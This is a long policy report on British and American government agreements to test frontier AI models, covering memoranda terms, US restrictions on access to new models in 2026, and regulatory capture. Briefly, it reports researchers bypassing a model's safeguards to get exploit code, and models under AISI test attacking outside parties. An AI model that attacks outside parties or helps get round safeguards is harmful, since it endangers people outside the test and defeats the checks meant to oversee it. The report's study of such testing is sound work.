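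On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover testing before and after release, along with other research. NIST's notice mixes the agreements' terms with descriptions of common practice. It says developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, but not whether any agreement requires this. It also says the agreements "support" testing in classified environments, though they may not require it. The notice refers to "voluntary product improvements", so companies decide whether to make the fixes CAISI suggests.

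Microsoft gives the fullest account of any of the three in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. The company says it will work with CAISI and NIST on better methods of adversarial testing, including shared datasets and procedures that other testers could repeat. It announced an agreement with AISI at the same time, covering dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots respond to people in sensitive situations. Microsoft promised to share what it learns but didn't mention whether either government could publish a result the company disliked.

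Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three agreements and did not explain why.

#### A second, more secret arrangement

In June 2026 the president signed an executive order that added another route for early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) sets out how it works. National security agencies build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that passes a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

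Thirty days is more precise than "priority" access, but it is a maximum, and developers take part voluntarily. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. The federation objects that nobody outside would catch a mistake, and that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments. They have the necessary security clearance and don't depend on developers' money.

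On 3 August the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It didn't disclose the document, the tests or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

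### Publication, exit, payment and breach

The British memoranda set out few of the terms that anyone signing a product-testing agreement would want to know, and the American announcements set out almost none. Those terms include who may publish the results, who pays, who may end the agreement, and what happens if one side breaks it.

| Agreement | Who may publish? | Who may end it? | Who pays? | What happens on breach? |
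|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT and Anthropic, February 2025 | No clause | No clause and no end date | No clause | Not legally binding |
| DSIT and OpenAI, July 2025 | No clause | No clause and no end date | No clause | Not legally binding |
| DSIT and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | No clause | Lasts 36 months, with no clause on leaving early | No financial commitments | Not legally binding |
| DSIT and Cohere, June 2025; DSIT and ElevenLabs, June 2026 | No clause | No clause and no end date | No clause | Not legally binding |
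| DSIT and NVIDIA, two memoranda, June 2025 | No clause on who may publish | Timelines left to later agreements | Resources left to later agreements | Not legally binding |
| AISI and Google DeepMind, research memorandum, December 2025 | Joint publications planned; other terms not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| US institute with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024, later renegotiated | Not public | Not public | Not public | Voluntary; terms not public |
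| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Voluntary; terms not public |

**Publication.** AISI has published findings unfavorable to its partners, so it evidently has some freedom to do so. Nothing in the general memoranda protects that freedom. If a company asked AISI to hold back a bad result until after a launch, no clause in them would settle whether AISI had to agree.

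Transformer reports that the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. CAISI and AISI still published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, but by November ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

Politicians from both parties objected when CAISI stopped publishing. On 30 June the Republican senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials to let it resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that more published research would help American developers of models and tests (Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In August the Democratic representative Ro Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm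 Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). A clause that stopped companies from blocking publication wouldn't have helped, because the order came from the testers' own superiors.

Since the British memoranda aren't legally binding, either side can presumably withdraw at any time. The 36 months in the Google DeepMind memorandum are better understood as an expected duration than as a guarantee. The American agreements may contain a notice period, but none is public.

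**Payment.** The government press release repeats that the Google DeepMind memorandum includes no financial commitments. Each side probably pays its own staff. This keeps costs down for taxpayers, but free help can also be arranged without competition. *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* (Kirkwood, 2025) cites a Guardian report about a separate agreement with Google Cloud. A government source told the newspaper there was no public tender because "no money was changing hands". If a department also held no tender for a free trial under a memorandum, the company would gain experience and contacts that its rivals lacked, even though the memorandum gave it no formal advantage.

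A court is unlikely to enforce a British memorandum, so a government that believes a company has breached one may have to seek new laws. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasts the American agreements of 2024 with SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that would have punished violations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the federal agreement, writing that it was "important that this happens at the national level". The governor of California vetoed the bill a month later. A breach would also often be difficult to prove, because a promise to explore something is hard to break.

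### What Parliament and the press found out

When an MP asked in March 2026 about "specific, measurable deliverables", Narayan referred the MP to the memoranda on the government's website, according to the answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament. The memoranda contain no numerical targets, so in effect he named no such deliverables. Without a target, the public can't tell whether the "dozens" of repairs he cited are more or fewer than the government hoped for.

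Narayan answered a companion question about how many of the department's AI agreements were with companies headquartered in the UK. He said that all five companies had "significant office presence or headquarters in the UK", and that a new commercial strategy would help British firms compete for government work, but he didn't give a number. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the party to its memorandum is Google LLC, of Mountain View, California.

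The same month, DSIT confirmed that it had run no trials under the OpenAI memorandum, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). DSIT was replying to a freedom of information request from Valliance, an AI consultancy with a commercial interest in how the government adopts AI.

The reply is weaker evidence of failure than the headline suggests, because it covered trials by one department and the Ministry of Justice was already working with OpenAI. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* also links the memorandum to the company's offer to store British customers' data in the UK. But OpenAI could have done all of this without a memorandum, so it's hard to know what difference signing one made.

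### The dispute over vagueness

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, called the OpenAI memorandum "very thin on detail". According to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*, she wanted to know which public data OpenAI could use for training, and to be assured that the data would stay in the UK under British law. She also recalled the Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted branch managers because of errors in its accounting software. Martha Dark of Foxglove, a group that campaigns against abuses of technology, accused the government of too readily believing "big tech's increasingly dodgy sales pitch". Wayne Holmes, who studies AI and education at University College London, thought that signing any memorandum with an AI company was "just crazy".

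DSIT answered that the partnership gave OpenAI no access to government datasets and that any purchase would go through the usual process. This addresses Onwurah's immediate worry about data, but not her wider complaint that the public couldn't see how the relationship would work. The Google DeepMind memorandum, five months later, did include a clause that rules out sharing personal data without a separate agreement, and it also had an end date. DSIT then left both out of the ElevenLabs memorandum in June 2026, so fuller terms haven't become standard.

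Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who signed the OpenAI memorandum, defended it by arguing that Britain had to remain "nimble", according to City AM's *Labour’s OpenAI deal lacks transparency*. NIST similarly says the American agreements had to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. This is a good argument. The first American agreements were signed in August 2024, almost a year before ChatGPT Agent was released. A contract that listed the products and tests in detail could easily have left it out, whereas a loose agreement about major new models can cover products developed later.

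Informality may also help with trust. The companies have given testers models without safeguards and lists of known weaknesses, and their lawyers might have been more reluctant to allow this if every finding could lead to a penalty. A minister who has signed only a memorandum can also try a product and decide not to buy it, without owing compensation. Supporters of the OpenAI memorandum told City AM that it was a prudent early step and that normal data protection rules would still apply to any later procurement.

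These are reasons for keeping the research agreements non-binding, at least while both sides are still learning. They are much weaker reasons for keeping the terms secret. Disclosing who may publish test results wouldn't reveal how to build a weapon, as the results themselves might. Britain's general memoranda are public, and companies have kept signing them. The testers could also report once a year how many models they had received, and how early, without slowing their work much.

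AISI and the two American developers did far more in 2025 than their general memoranda required, including weekly meetings, special versions of models and a safeguard rebuilt from scratch. A thin document therefore doesn't prove that the partnership is thin, as critics sometimes assume. But a company could stop nearly all of this work and still comply with the published text.

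## What happens when a government loses access to the models?

In 2026 the US government twice stopped foreigners from using or testing new American models. In June it ordered Anthropic to end foreigners' access, and in September it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from Britain's AISI. Britain's memoranda with the two companies gave it no enforceable right to access in either case.

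### June: an order against Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations it trusts to use the model for defensive cybersecurity. AISI was among the testers who attacked Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

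Three days later, at 5:21pm Washington time, Anthropic received a directive under export controls, the rules that let the US government keep sensitive technology from foreigners. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

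Under American export rules, letting a foreigner use controlled technology can count as an export even if the foreigner is in the United States. A British tester working in California would therefore have lost access just like one in London. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

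Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it also says that CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

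There is still a case for what the government did. Officials who hear that someone has bypassed a model's safeguards can't know at once whether the method unlocks one harmless task or a whole range of attacks, and a temporary stop gives them time to find out. The order also led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The company accepts that a government should be able to stop unsafe releases, but it objected that the letter gave no details, that officials had described the evidence only verbally, and that the decision lacked a transparent legal process.

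On 26 June the government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about their access. AISI had the model by 28 July, when its security staff noticed the incident involving Mythos 5.

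The US government had a closer partnership with Anthropic after the dispute. The company promised it earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work beside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests. Anthropic's announcement contained no similar promise to Britain. Officially, no company needed the US government's approval to release a model, but Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

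### June and July: requests to OpenAI

In late June the White House asked OpenAI, rather than ordering it, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that both sides considered the model "on par" with Mythos, and that OpenAI agreed to the request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

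The government had no established procedure for the request. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* explains that the president had promised in a June executive order that the voluntary process for early access would not become a licensing regime. But OpenAI's executives said the process did not exist yet, so the company had no published rules to follow and no deadline to hold the government to. The request was also hard to refuse because, two weeks earlier, the same government had forced a competitor to withdraw its best products.

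The government's informal control outlasted the export order. In mid-July, CNBC's sources said officials were now deciding which organisations could join Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). A White House official replied that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (Benzinga, *Trump Administration Seeks Control*). The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can make the final decision and still feel it has to ask the government first.

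### September: Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to all customers. It released Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model with its full abilities in hacking and biology, only to approved users (AWS, 2026). Jones (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing, the first time it had bypassed the institute before a release. American testers did get the model.

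Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was coordinating with the US government to include more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. It did not say in this explanation who had decided on the restriction. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to "collaborate closely" with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

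AISI still had some access to new American models at this point. In the same week, it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated as having a "critical" level of hacking ability. Even so, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports fears that American developers were becoming more protectionist.

### September and October: the White House's request

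On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered the three models released that week.

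The companies' response is less certain. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed, citing Mythos 5.1 as the example. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, so it is unclear whether it held back a model it would otherwise have shared.

It is also unclear whether the White House was behind the decision on Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes that decision to the request. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's story, so this can be true only if officials had already made the request privately. They may well have, since they were reportedly approving the partners for such models in July. Or Anthropic may have kept the model back without being asked because it expected the government to object.

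On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. According to Butcher's summary, AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied for it privately. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper stories, but it may have been longer. Mythos 5.1 had been released 40 days earlier by then, and the reports don't mention whether AISI received that model when access resumed.

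The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the change as permission for American developers to share models with Britain without getting into trouble with their own government. Developers were still not required to share them. The British government's tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon that month suggest that testing was continuing in practice. However, the September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Google tests are weak evidence about those two companies.

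### What AISI could still test

Like any customer, AISI could test the new public models, including Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, after their release. It could measure their general abilities, look for ways past their safeguards, and report its findings to the companies. It could also keep studying open-weight models. The US government's planned review of new models, which officials were discussing with companies in August, would cover only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

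Mythos 5.1 was harder to replace. AISI could use Fable 5.1, which TechSpot describes as a version of the same underlying model with safeguards that block some high-risk work. Testing it would show how well the safeguards held, but much less about the underlying model's hacking abilities. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July, its system passed blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, so a tester with only public access to Fable 5 would have received Opus 4.8's answers to the most dangerous questions.

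A customer who loses access to a model can often use an older one instead. In June, a department that used Fable 5 to summarise documents could have switched to Opus 4.8 and probably lost little. But a tester can learn almost nothing about whether Fable 5 is dangerous by testing Opus 4.8.

Even a short interruption can also cause AISI to miss the chance to test a model before its release. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before it was released, so a company could finish a model, have it tested and release it during a 17-day interruption.

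### Two governments and a company

AISI needs the agreement of both the developer and the US government to get access to a model. Before 2026, access seemed to depend mainly on developers' willingness to cooperate, but the events of that year showed that the US government can stop a willing developer from sharing. When the White House changed its mind in October, Anthropic was allowed to share models with AISI but could still choose not to.

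Britain's options depend on whether the company or the US government is the obstacle. If a company is reluctant, AISI can offer better testing, agree to protect its secrets, or ask ministers to press it. A law compelling developers to provide access could also help, although a company might then face contradictory orders from London and Washington. If the US government objects, AISI can do very little by itself, and ministers have to raise the matter with Washington, as Narayan did. Adding another American developer would not help much, because the same government could stop all of them.

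To respond properly, Britain needs to know who made the decision. In June this was easy, because the US government sent a formal letter and Anthropic announced it within hours. In September it was much harder. The request became public through a newspaper, the companies didn't comment, and outsiders still can't tell who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1. A private request is easier for a government to make, deny or withdraw than a formal order, so requests are probably the more likely form of interruption in future.

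Stronger memoranda would have solved only part of the problem. A promise of 30 days' access before every release would have made it harder for Anthropic to leave AISI out by choice or because of an informal request, but it would not have overridden an export order. Britain could get some protection from an agreement with the United States itself, for example one under which AISI and its American counterpart received new models at the same time. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a workshop held five days after the June order, considers a broader arrangement in which the United States would guarantee other countries access to frontier AI in return for commitments on safety and security. The memo warns that many countries don't currently trust American guarantees, and that those with nothing the United States wants would have little to bargain with.

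### Sovereignty as leverage

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee used the June restrictions as evidence against the government's approach to technology. Its report, *Science diplomacy* (2026), appeared on 7 July, a week after the US lifted the controls on Anthropic's models. According to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, the committee criticised the government for treating sovereignty as leverage. On the government's view, Britain can be strong in some parts of a technology that other countries need, which gives them a reason not to cut it off from the rest. Britain then doesn't need to own every part, from the chips to the finished models.

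The committee thought the events of June showed how precarious this was. Chi Onwurah, its chair, said leverage "may not be sufficient" in a global race for technologies such as AI. She called for a realistic plan to build British capabilities in critical areas, and said that without one the country would risk "having its access cut off at the whim of its partners". The committee also found that the government had not set out which partners and technologies mattered most, or what it wanted from its partnerships. It said a shortage of specialist investors was driving promising British inventions abroad.

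The June order is a good example for the committee. It applied to every foreigner, and the terms Anthropic described made no exception for allies. Any leverage Britain had did not prevent it. In explaining how the order ended, Anthropic described new safeguards and promises to the US government.

It is less clear what Britain should do instead. The Stanford memo notes that experts widely regard complete technological independence as unfeasible. It recommends treating sovereignty as the ability to make choices in the national interest, and expects most countries to combine guaranteed access to foreign models with some domestic capacity in case they lose that access. A British model good enough for most government work would reduce the damage from another loss of access like the one in June, but AISI would still need access to the next American model like Mythos in order to test it.

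According to the memo, leverage is also likely to lose value when a country uses it. A country that threatens to withhold minerals or data may be able to do so only once, because the other side will then look for another supplier. AISI can use its expertise as leverage repeatedly, because that expertise helps the companies and the US government instead of threatening them. Each serious fault AISI finds gives them a reason to invite it back. But testers need to work on the newest models to stay good at testing them, so a long loss of access would weaken AISI's position just when it needed to bargain.

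### Should the United States go first?

In September, White House officials wanted to make sure that American systems were safe before companies shared new models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This makes sense for a model that is very good at finding security holes, because early access lets the US government look for weaknesses in its own networks and repair them before more people have the means to find them. Giving more organisations access to a model without safeguards also increases the chance that something goes wrong. AISI's own July incident, in which models under test attacked outside parties, makes this worry harder to dismiss. If Britain had a frontier developer of its own, its government would probably want first access too.

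The argument is much weaker for models that are already public. By the time Politico reported the request, anyone could use Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Keeping them from AISI could protect American systems only to the extent that AISI would have received versions with fewer safeguards than the public had. Mythos 5.1, which was never public, is a far better example of a model the US might want to keep to itself for a while.

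AISI also seems unlikely to be the main security risk. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, a foreign government that wanted a new model would probably try to steal it from the company first, and keeping the model from British testers would do little to prevent that.

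Some of what American officials said had little to do with security. Asked for the reason, a senior official told Politico it was "because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had worked on Fable 5 before its launch in June, so this is true only if American testers also went first then. President Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian summary of the Telegraph's story. These remarks suggest that the administration cared about national ownership as well as the safety of its networks.

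The US government can receive a model first without excluding AISI. If it received a model six weeks before launch and finished testing in three, Britain would still have three weeks, which is longer than it has sometimes had. But if the American review lasts until launch, British testers see the model only when everybody else does. American users would also lose out, because AISI is much better funded than its American counterpart.

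### Does the quick reversal show that AISI has bargaining power?

Butcher called the restoration of access "a big win for the UK", and there are reasons to agree. The administration gave way within weeks, after a British minister pressed it to. It had little to gain from pleasing a government it disagreed with about regulation. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wanted common international safety standards, while Trump wanted companies to police themselves. AISI's reputation may have helped. Bloomberg describes AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, and both companies had publicly credited it with improving their products.

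But access might have returned without any British pressure. The White House had asked the companies to wait only until American testers had finished, so the request was temporary from the start. The administration's attitude was also changing. On 9 October, two days before the Telegraph's story, its new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Straits Times treats the decision on AISI as a sign of the same softer approach. The companies had their own reasons to want British testing and may also have argued for it.

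The public evidence isn't enough to choose between these explanations. The account of Narayan's lobbying comes from a British newspaper, and neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented. No one has reported that Britain offered anything in return. The speed of the reversal suggests that the White House didn't value the restriction very highly, and that British objections were enough, or nearly enough, to reverse it. Britain might have less success if Washington considered a model truly dangerous.

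Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted, and suggest that it build up work that depends less on early testing. It could help British companies that check AI systems become trusted suppliers, and set the requirements for testing AI used in critical infrastructure. It could also lead research into how to verify that AI developers and governments are keeping their promises. They think AISI could act as an honest broker on such technical questions because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. This work would give other countries more reasons to value the institute, and much of it could continue during another interruption in access. But it wouldn't replace what AISI loses when it can't test a new model before release.

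## Can a close partnership bend a government's judgement?

Testers who can lose access to a company's models have a reason to keep the company happy. They may also like its engineers, rely on its documents and hope to work there one day. These ties give the company chances to influence their judgement, but don't prove that it has made their reports more lenient. Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem in airlines, banks and oil drilling for more than fifty years, and some have worked out what evidence would prove such influence.

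### How to tell whether an industry has captured an agency

The economist George Stigler set out the best-known theory of how industries influence regulation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, although people often assumed its purpose was to protect the public. The state can give industries subsidies, fixed prices and protection from new competitors, and politicians get votes and money in return. The public pays for this, but each person loses so little that hardly anyone finds it worth objecting. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start up since its creation in 1938.

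In Stigler's account, companies wanted more regulation, as long as it hurt their rivals. Later researchers added cases in which companies wanted less regulation, or wanted inspectors to ignore violations. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States before the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers in 2010. Its staff had accepted meals, gifts and sometimes illegal payments from oil companies, and had rubber-stamped inspection reports.

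In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss warn that people are too quick to allege capture whenever an agency does something an industry likes. They use the word only for regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove capture, an accuser must state what the public interest required, clearly enough for others to dispute it, and show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser must also show that the industry deliberately did something that could plausibly have caused the move.

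Suppose AISI found a serious flaw in a model and published it a month after the launch. To prove capture, a critic would have to show that earlier publication would have served the public better, even though it might have helped attackers. The critic would also need evidence that AISI would otherwise have published sooner, and that the company had pressed for the delay. The delay alone would prove little, since AISI might have been short of staff, but an email from the company asking AISI to wait would be strong evidence of pressure.

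Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak from strong capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation. Under weak capture, the agency still does some good, but less than it should. A testing body that found real faults but described them too gently would be weakly captured, and closing it would make things worse.

### What experts said about AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts about capture in American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* in January and February 2024. They held 17 interviews, one of them with a group. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, and four with European and British experts. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed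 each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, computing power and jobs | 10 |
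| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing only the helpful part | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing policy through the press | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, and favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

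Despite these numbers, most of the experts didn't think that American AI policy was already captured, but they did worry about how much influence the industry had. They mostly feared that rules would be too weak, or that there would be none at all. Stigler's original fear, that companies would use regulation to keep out competitors, came up in only three interviews, and one expert thought it hardly applied to an industry where training a model could cost a billion dollars.

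The interviews also show why capture in AI policy is hard to prove. When Wei and colleagues asked what regulation should achieve, they got 14 goals, including preventing harm, innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty. A light rule may seem like good policy to an expert who cares most about innovation, but a favour to the industry to one who cares most about preventing harm.

The counts show which channels experts thought important, not how often companies used them or whether they worked. The interviews took place before the first American testing agreements, so they are mostly about lobbying over laws. To get a more favourable test report, a company needs to influence a few dozen scientists who have seen the model for themselves, rather than the politicians it would need to persuade to weaken a bill.

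Other writers disagree about how far the problem has gone. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describe AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law and accuse governments of complicity. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have been remarkably unlikely to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, and that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from many other groups, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know much more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Frontier AI meets all three, so it is reasonable to expect more attempts at capture than in most industries.

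### How influence could reach a government tester

A developer decides which documents a tester sees. Experts gave Wei and colleagues examples of companies withholding information, including how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 compared with earlier models. AISI is in a better position than an official who has only a company's slides, because it can run its own tests and check the company's claims against the results. It depends on the company much more for things it can't measure, such as what went into the training data or how the model behaved when the company's staff used it.

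**Research questions.** A company can influence which questions a tester asks without interfering with the answers. One of the experts complained that attention to the text and images AI produces had distracted from its use in policing, surveillance and war. Something similar could happen in a testing partnership. AISI and Google DeepMind agreed on what to study first, and Anthropic gave testers its own criteria for judging whether an answer broke its rules. Those criteria are suitable for testing whether a safeguard works as the company intended, but a tester who used nothing else would never find that the rules themselves were too lax. The largest known change to AISI's agenda came from British ministers, who removed bias and freedom of speech from its mission in 2025.

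The public memoranda don't protect AISI's right to publish. A company could take advantage of this without a veto by asking for more time to fix a flaw, disputing the method, or suggesting that a paragraph might help attackers. Any of these requests could be fair, and responsible testers will agree to some of them. An outsider who saw only the final report couldn't tell whether the changes were justified.

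AISI pays less than the companies it tests, and the same small group of people can work for either. Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became AISI's chief scientist. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, had led a research team at OpenAI. One of Wei's experts compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible specialists lacked ties to the industry. Others didn't think this "revolving door" between government and industry was a major problem yet.

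Research on other agencies suggests that the prospect of a future job can make officials either more lenient or tougher. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later left for private law firms had mostly been tougher in their cases, probably because toughness showed off their skill. An AI tester could also impress a future employer by breaking its safeguards, but urging the government to delay a profitable product may not help the tester's career.

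Testers can worry about losing access to a developer's models even if the developer never threatens them. AISI had published its findings on Mythos 5's attacks by early August 2026, and on 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. Nobody has reported a connection, but a cautious manager at AISI might still remember the order of events when the next awkward report is ready.

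In work on the 2008 financial crisis, the legal scholar James Kwak argued that regulators can come to favour an industry because they identify with its people, admire them or know them well. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) also describes a cultural side to regulatory capture, in which an industry's ideas become dominant. None of the experts told Wei and colleagues that AI regulators identified with the industry as Kwak described, but seven worried about the influence of status, and one thought that politicians wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

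Even before a safety partnership begins, the testers and developers have often trained in the same field, read the same papers and come to fear the same disasters. Their shared beliefs can lead them to overlook the same things. For example, if everyone involved thinks better safeguards are the answer to dangerous models, they may not spend much time on whether the company should have built the model at all.

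Ministers may be easier to influence than testers. Computing reported that Martha Dark of Foxglove said Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wanted to put "the big tech fox in charge of the henhouse". She was talking about his agreement with OpenAI, not about AISI's scientists. Kyle's department was responsible both for AISI and for attracting AI investment to Britain. A minister who has just announced a partnership with a company has a political reason to hope that its next model passes its tests.

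### What happened when someone else paid the auditors

The best experimental evidence on this kind of problem comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study of factories conducted with the environmental regulator in the western Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator required certain plants to have private auditors measure their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too much pollution could lose the customer.

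The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers changed the arrangement in about half of them, chosen at random, by assigning each plant an auditor at random and paying the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians then revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

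Under the old system, the auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors often recorded values just below the limit, which suggests that many hadn't measured honestly. Under the new system, they were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

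Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly in the plants with the new rules. Changing the rules was enough to make much the same people report differently, so the old results weren't simply the work of a few dishonest auditors.

This is strong evidence about auditors whom the inspected company chooses and pays, so it applies most directly to private firms that AI developers hire to test their models. Taxpayers fund AISI, and its scientists earn the same salary whether or not Anthropic likes their reports. This removes the most obvious cause of the false readings in Gujarat.

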